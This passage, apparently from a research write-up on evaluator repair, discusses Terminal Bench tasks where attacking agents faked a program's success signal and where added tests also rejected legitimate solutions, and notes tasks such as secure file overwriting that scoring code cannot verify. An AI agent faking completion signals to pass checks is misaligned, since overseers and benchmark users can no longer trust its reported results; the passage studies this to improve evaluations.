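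The repairs more clearly hurt legitimate attempts on Terminal Bench, where these passed less often afterwards even with a real solver in the repair loop. One task was to correct a program that fits a statistical model. Some attackers had faked the signal that the program had finished successfully, so the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test blocked the fake, but it also rejected legitimate programs that added a standard guard against overfitting. An evolutionary search using that evaluator could not discover improvements of this kind.

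Changes to the scoring code cannot fix some tasks. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as if the agent had only deleted the file.
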